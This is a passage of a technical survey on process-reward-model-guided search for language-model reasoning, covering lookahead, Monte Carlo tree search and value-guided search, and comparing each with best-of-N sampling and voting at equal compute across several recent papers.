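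Lookahead search is meant to improve the PRM's step scores. To score a step, it has the policy generate up to k further steps, always choosing the most probable token, and uses the PRM's score at the end of that extension. The PRM then scores a point closer to the final answer, but the search uses k + 1 times as much compute.

A developer can also score less often. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats beam search and best-of-N as settings of one algorithm that differ in how much text the policy writes between scores. A small PRM's scores often changed little from step to step, so many checks were redundant. Adapting the interval between scores gave up to 3.1% higher accuracy than beam search and 3.6% higher than best-of-N, while cutting computation by more than 52%.

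### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search decides once whether to keep a prefix. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead records how promising each explored prefix looks and can return to one it has neglected. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, used it with a policy and critic trained together by PPO. Before choosing each token, their program runs a number of simulations, each with four stages:

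1. **Select.** Starting from the current text, the search moves down the tree to a prefix it has not yet explored. At each prefix s it takes the action a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c π(a|s) √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)). Here N(s) and N(s′) count the visits to the prefix before and after the action, and the constant c controls exploration.
2. **Expand.** The policy supplies its most probable next tokens as new branches.
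3. **Evaluate.** The critic estimates the value of the selected prefix. If the answer is complete, the search uses the terminal reward instead.
4. **Back up.** The search passes the result back towards the start. The estimated value of each earlier prefix becomes the average of its branches' action values, weighted by their visits.

After the last simulation, the program chooses the next token based on how often the search visited each branch. The policy's probability π(a|s) is the prior. It directs early visits to likely tokens, and it influences a branch less as the search visits that branch more.

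The same formula works for whole steps. Suppose the search has visited the example prompt 16 times, then continued to A's opening 11 times and to B's and C's twice each (the first visit only evaluated the prompt). With c = 1, A's opening gets 0.80 + 0.4 × 4/12 = 0.93, B's gets 0.50 + 0.3 × 4/3 = 0.90, and C's gets 0.60 + 0.3 × 4/3 = 1.00. The next simulation therefore explores C's opening, which has a lower value than A's but has been visited far less.

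In Cinquin and colleagues' version of MCTS, the policy finishes each solution, a PRM scores only the end, and the search averages those scores back through the tree. The search therefore never relies on a PRM's score for an unfinished answer.

In *Leveraging Constrained Monte Carlo Tree Search to Generate Reliable Long Chain-of-Thought*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use one PRM for both Q and V. Each action in their search is a fixed instruction, such as to plan or to check the work. The PRM first rates the instruction and then the text the policy generates in response. The search sums both ratings over all steps in the path, so the total isn't a return in the usual sense, and a longer path can score higher.

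With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this search averaged 87.1% on nine mathematics datasets, compared with 83.3% for majority voting and 85.4% for single answers from a 72-billion-parameter model. Replacing the PRM with hand-written rules and the language model's own ratings lowered the search's average to 83.9%. The search could also prompt the policy to use programming tools, so its lead over voting doesn't come from the PRM alone.

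### Which scores can guide a search?

A preference reward model is usually a poor guide for searching over unfinished answers. Ordinary training doesn't determine how it scores them, so a search that kept only the highest-scoring ones could discard good ones almost at random.

In one exception, a reward model intended only for finished answers also helped guide search. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* trained this Bradley-Terry model on its reasoning traces. Accuracy was 42.3% when the model both guided the search and weighted the vote, compared with 40.6% when it only weighted the vote. The paper attributes this result to its training data. A model trained with a preference loss can therefore give useful scores to prefixes, but the loss doesn't ensure this, so a developer would have to test for it.

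A forecast made for one policy can mislead a search that uses another. Values from the original example policy would probably make the search drop the line 500 − 40, even if the search uses the policy that rechecks its work and usually succeeds from there. Forecasts can also be too high if they come from a policy that can finish a difficult argument and the search uses one that can't.

The problem is worse when a PRM scores text unlike its training data. Snell and colleagues first trained a PRM on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4, and used it with Google's PaLM 2. Even best-of-N readily found wrong solutions that this PRM overrated. They therefore labelled solutions with rollouts from their own PaLM 2 policy.

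Correctness scores don't depend on a policy, but they also don't show which correct prefix to extend. A beam can fill up with prefixes whose statements are true but don't help solve the problem. The scores are more useful for removing prefixes that contain errors, provided the policy is unlikely to correct those errors later.

A critic meets two of the requirements, since PPO trains it on unfinished answers and on the policy that will complete them. Developers usually discard the critic after training, but Liu and colleagues used it in MCTS on four text-generation tasks. MCTS raised the success rate by 34 percentage points when the policy had to continue a negative prompt with positive text, and by 26 points in the reverse case. Choosing the best of 50 samples with the same critic gave little or no improvement. MCTS also reduced toxicity by a relative 34% and raised a chatbot's win rate with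 human judges by 5 percentage points.

The search needed one change to work with PPO. Standard MCTS starts untried branches at a value of zero, but the critic's values could be in the tens, so the search never explored those branches. Liu and colleagues instead started each new branch at the value of the prefix before it.

These results may not hold for every critic used in mathematical reasoning. A critic can often recognise the sentiment of a half-written sentence from its words, but the value of a half-written proof may depend on a subtle error. Kazemnejad and colleagues' critic was close to chance at choosing the best of five next steps in mathematics.

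### When search beats best-of-N

Snell and colleagues compared beam search, lookahead search and best-of-N with weighted voting on 500 MATH problems, with budgets of up to 256 generated answers. With small budgets, beam search was much more accurate than best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it was often the less accurate of the two. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same budget.

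The results depended on problem difficulty. The team sorted the problems into five levels by how often the policy solved each one in 2,048 attempts, then compared budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

| Difficulty for the policy | Beam search compared with best-of-N |
|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 (easiest) | Accuracy falls as the budget grows |
| Levels 3 and 4 | Consistently better |
| Level 5 (hardest) | Neither method makes much progress |

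On easy problems, the policy already produces many right answers, and the PRM scores most of them correctly. More search then mainly finds solutions that the PRM scores too highly, which is a form of over-optimisation. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others stopped after one or two steps. On harder problems, right answers are rare enough that the benefit of steering the policy towards them outweighs the harm from the PRM's errors.

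A system could therefore choose its method based on a problem's difficulty. In the best case, this nearly matched best-of-N with 16 answers instead of 64. Estimating difficulty from the PRM's scores, without an answer key, worked almost as well at small compute budgets. But the comparison leaves out the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty, so this approach saves compute only if a system can estimate difficulty with much less.

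*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found the same reversal with other models. In one setting, plain repeated sampling overtook guided search at four samples and was about 20% ahead at 32. Search helped most on moderately difficult problems, as in Snell and colleagues' results, and at large budgets it fell further behind on harder problems.

A larger search budget can also reduce accuracy outside mathematics. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) used a 72-billion-parameter mathematics PRM to guide beam search for data-analysis agents. As the budget increased, accuracy fell from 33.56% to 30.89%, then rose to 32.44%. The paper attributes this instability to reward hacking, though unfamiliar tasks probably made the PRM's errors more common.

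### Guiding long chains of reasoning

Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so a line is often too small a unit to score. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* scores blocks of 4,096 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter value model predicts whether the completed answer will be correct. The search samples two continuations of each prefix, keeps the higher-scoring half and chooses the final answer by weighted vote. At larger budgets, it runs several independent searches so that the answers don't all share the same beginning.

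The main test used four high-school mathematics competitions. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a budget of 256 generations per problem. A single answer was right 19.4% of the time on average.

| Scoring model | Weighted voting without search | Search with weighted voting |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's value model (1.5B) | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| The paper's Bradley-Terry model (1.5B) | 40.6 | 42.3 |
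| Math-Shepherd's PRM (7B) | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8 | 40.2 |

Plain voting reached 39.7%. The value model added 6.0 points, 3.5 from weighting the vote and 2.5 from the search. The older PRMs added little in either role, probably because they were trained on much shorter solutions.

To isolate the effect of guidance, the researchers ran the same search but chose blocks at random, using the value model only for the final vote. Accuracy was lower at every budget, so scoring unfinished answers did help. But when the guided search ended with best-of-N instead of a weighted vote, it no longer had an advantage over sampling complete answers.

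Part of the benefit may come from more answers finishing within the length limit. Up to half of the policy's unguided answers reached the limit without finishing, and the value model's training labels counted unfinished answers as failures. Guided answers averaged 11,219 tokens, compared with 12,793 without guidance. Steering the policy towards answers that finish can raise accuracy even if the score doesn't measure the quality of the mathematics.

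Guidance helped less with stronger policies. The value model was trained on rollouts from the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, search averaged 56.4% and plain voting 50.5%. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, the averages were 61.0% and 59.6%, and on AIME 2025 search scored 59.6% against 67.0% for voting. The paper suggests that the larger model's reasoning differed too much from the value model's training data. It recommends training a new value model on rollouts from a policy of similar ability.

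### Why search magnifies errors in the scores

Suppose a search keeps only the highest-scoring prefix from a set in which just one can still lead to the right answer. The PRM's scores contain independent random errors, and without them the good prefix would score higher than the others by two standard deviations of the error. With one bad prefix in the set, the search discards the good one 8% of the time. With fifteen, it does so about 40% of the time, because the good prefix must outscore all of them, including the one whose error raises its score the most.

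*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a general lower bound on this kind of failure. The bound rises with the noise in the scores and the number of dead ends, and falls with the number of good prefixes. Sampling more steps makes it more likely that at least one is good but also adds dead ends, so it doesn't always help. The risk accumulates over a solution. If a search has a 5% chance of losing its last good prefix at each of ten steps, it fails about 40% of the time. Keeping several prefixes reduces the risk, because the search then fails only if several errors coincide.

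The proof treats a prefix as a dead end only if no continuation reaches the right answer. A policy that corrects its mistakes can recover from most prefixes, so losing one good prefix is less likely to rule out a right answer than in the theory. In practice, errors are also often correlated, because a PRM that overrates one prefix tends to overrate similar ones.

Joo and Klabjan's method uses that similarity. It keeps the m prefixes that maximise total score minus a penalty for resembling one another, rather than the m with the highest scores. If the PRM's scores are wrong for one kind of approach, the search still has others. The table compares methods on MATH-500 with equal numbers of solutions in progress.

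| Policy | Solutions | Best-of-N | Ordinary guided beam search | Beam search with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Ordinary guided search was no better than best-of-N in three of the four comparisons. The penalty raised its accuracy by 0.6 to 4.4 points. The average improvements of 17% to 35% in the abstract are relative gains, and small changes on AIME's 30 problems inflate them. The study doesn't include majority voting.

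Cinquin and colleagues also found no benefit from search on their 23 benchmarks. Best-of-8 with the last score averaged 72.7% accuracy, beam search 71.8% to 71.9%, and MCTS 71.2%. None of these differences was significant, but both search methods generated considerably more tokens. At least one of the eight sampled solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so a better score for choosing among them could have improved accuracy more than search did.

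They attribute the result to unreliable scores on unfinished answers. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even an exact value predicts the outcome less well when more of the answer remains to be written, so this decline alone doesn't show that the PRM is faulty. But it makes early pruning risky, whatever the cause.

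### Search, sampling and voting at equal compute

A fair comparison has to count the compute used to score answers as well as to write them. In *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*, Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026) counted every forward pass through a model. They studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked answer and reveals its tokens in no fixed order over 128 passes, so an unfinished answer is a text with gaps rather than a prefix.

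The PRM learned from final-answer labels, so it estimates a value. The guided search runs K copies for 64 passes, scores them and keeps the best. It then makes K new copies of the best one and repeats. The alternatives use almost the same compute to generate K independent answers, then choose one by majority vote or with an ORM. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Method | Forward passes, K = 8 | Accuracy, K = 8 | Accuracy, K = 32 |
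|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1,024 | 60.05 | 67.63 |
| Guided search | 1,040 | 65.18 | 70.02 |
| Independent answers chosen by an ORM | 1,032 | 75.13 | 82.71 |
| Independent answers, perfect choice | 1,024 | 81.05 | 91.13 |

Guided search was more accurate than voting but about 10 and 13 points less accurate than sampling with an outcome reward model (ORM). Even with 32 copies, guided search scored lower than the ORM did with eight answers. The ORM also scored higher on MATH (30.65% to 20.80%) and on MBPP, a set of programming tasks (63.04% to 50.88%).

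Zhan and colleagues traced the gap on GSM8K to two causes. First, the search discarded right answers. It reduced the average number of different final answers among eight candidates from 4.31 to 1.75, and even a perfect choice among them would have been right only 67.30% of the time. Second, the PRM, which had trained on answers at every stage of completion, was poor at choosing the final answer. With a gentler search, which resampled candidates instead of keeping only the best, a perfect choice would have been right 77.89% of the time, but the PRM chose correctly only 65.48% of the time. The same kind of PRM retrained on finished answers chose correctly from independent samples 75.40% of the time, matching the ORM.

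The programming tasks separate the two causes. The PRM judged finished programs well, reaching 65.47% accuracy when it chose among independently written ones. Using it to guide program generation instead lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, so the loss came from the guidance.

The exact figures may not apply to models that write from left to right. On those models, Joo and Klabjan found much smaller gaps between guided search and best-of-N, and value-guided search with long reasoning beat both plain and weighted voting. Zhan and colleagues also tested an unusually severe form of pruning. In 37.0% of cases, keeping only the highest-scoring candidate halfway through the process removed every candidate that would have led to a right answer. Keeping the top four reduced this to 9.9%.
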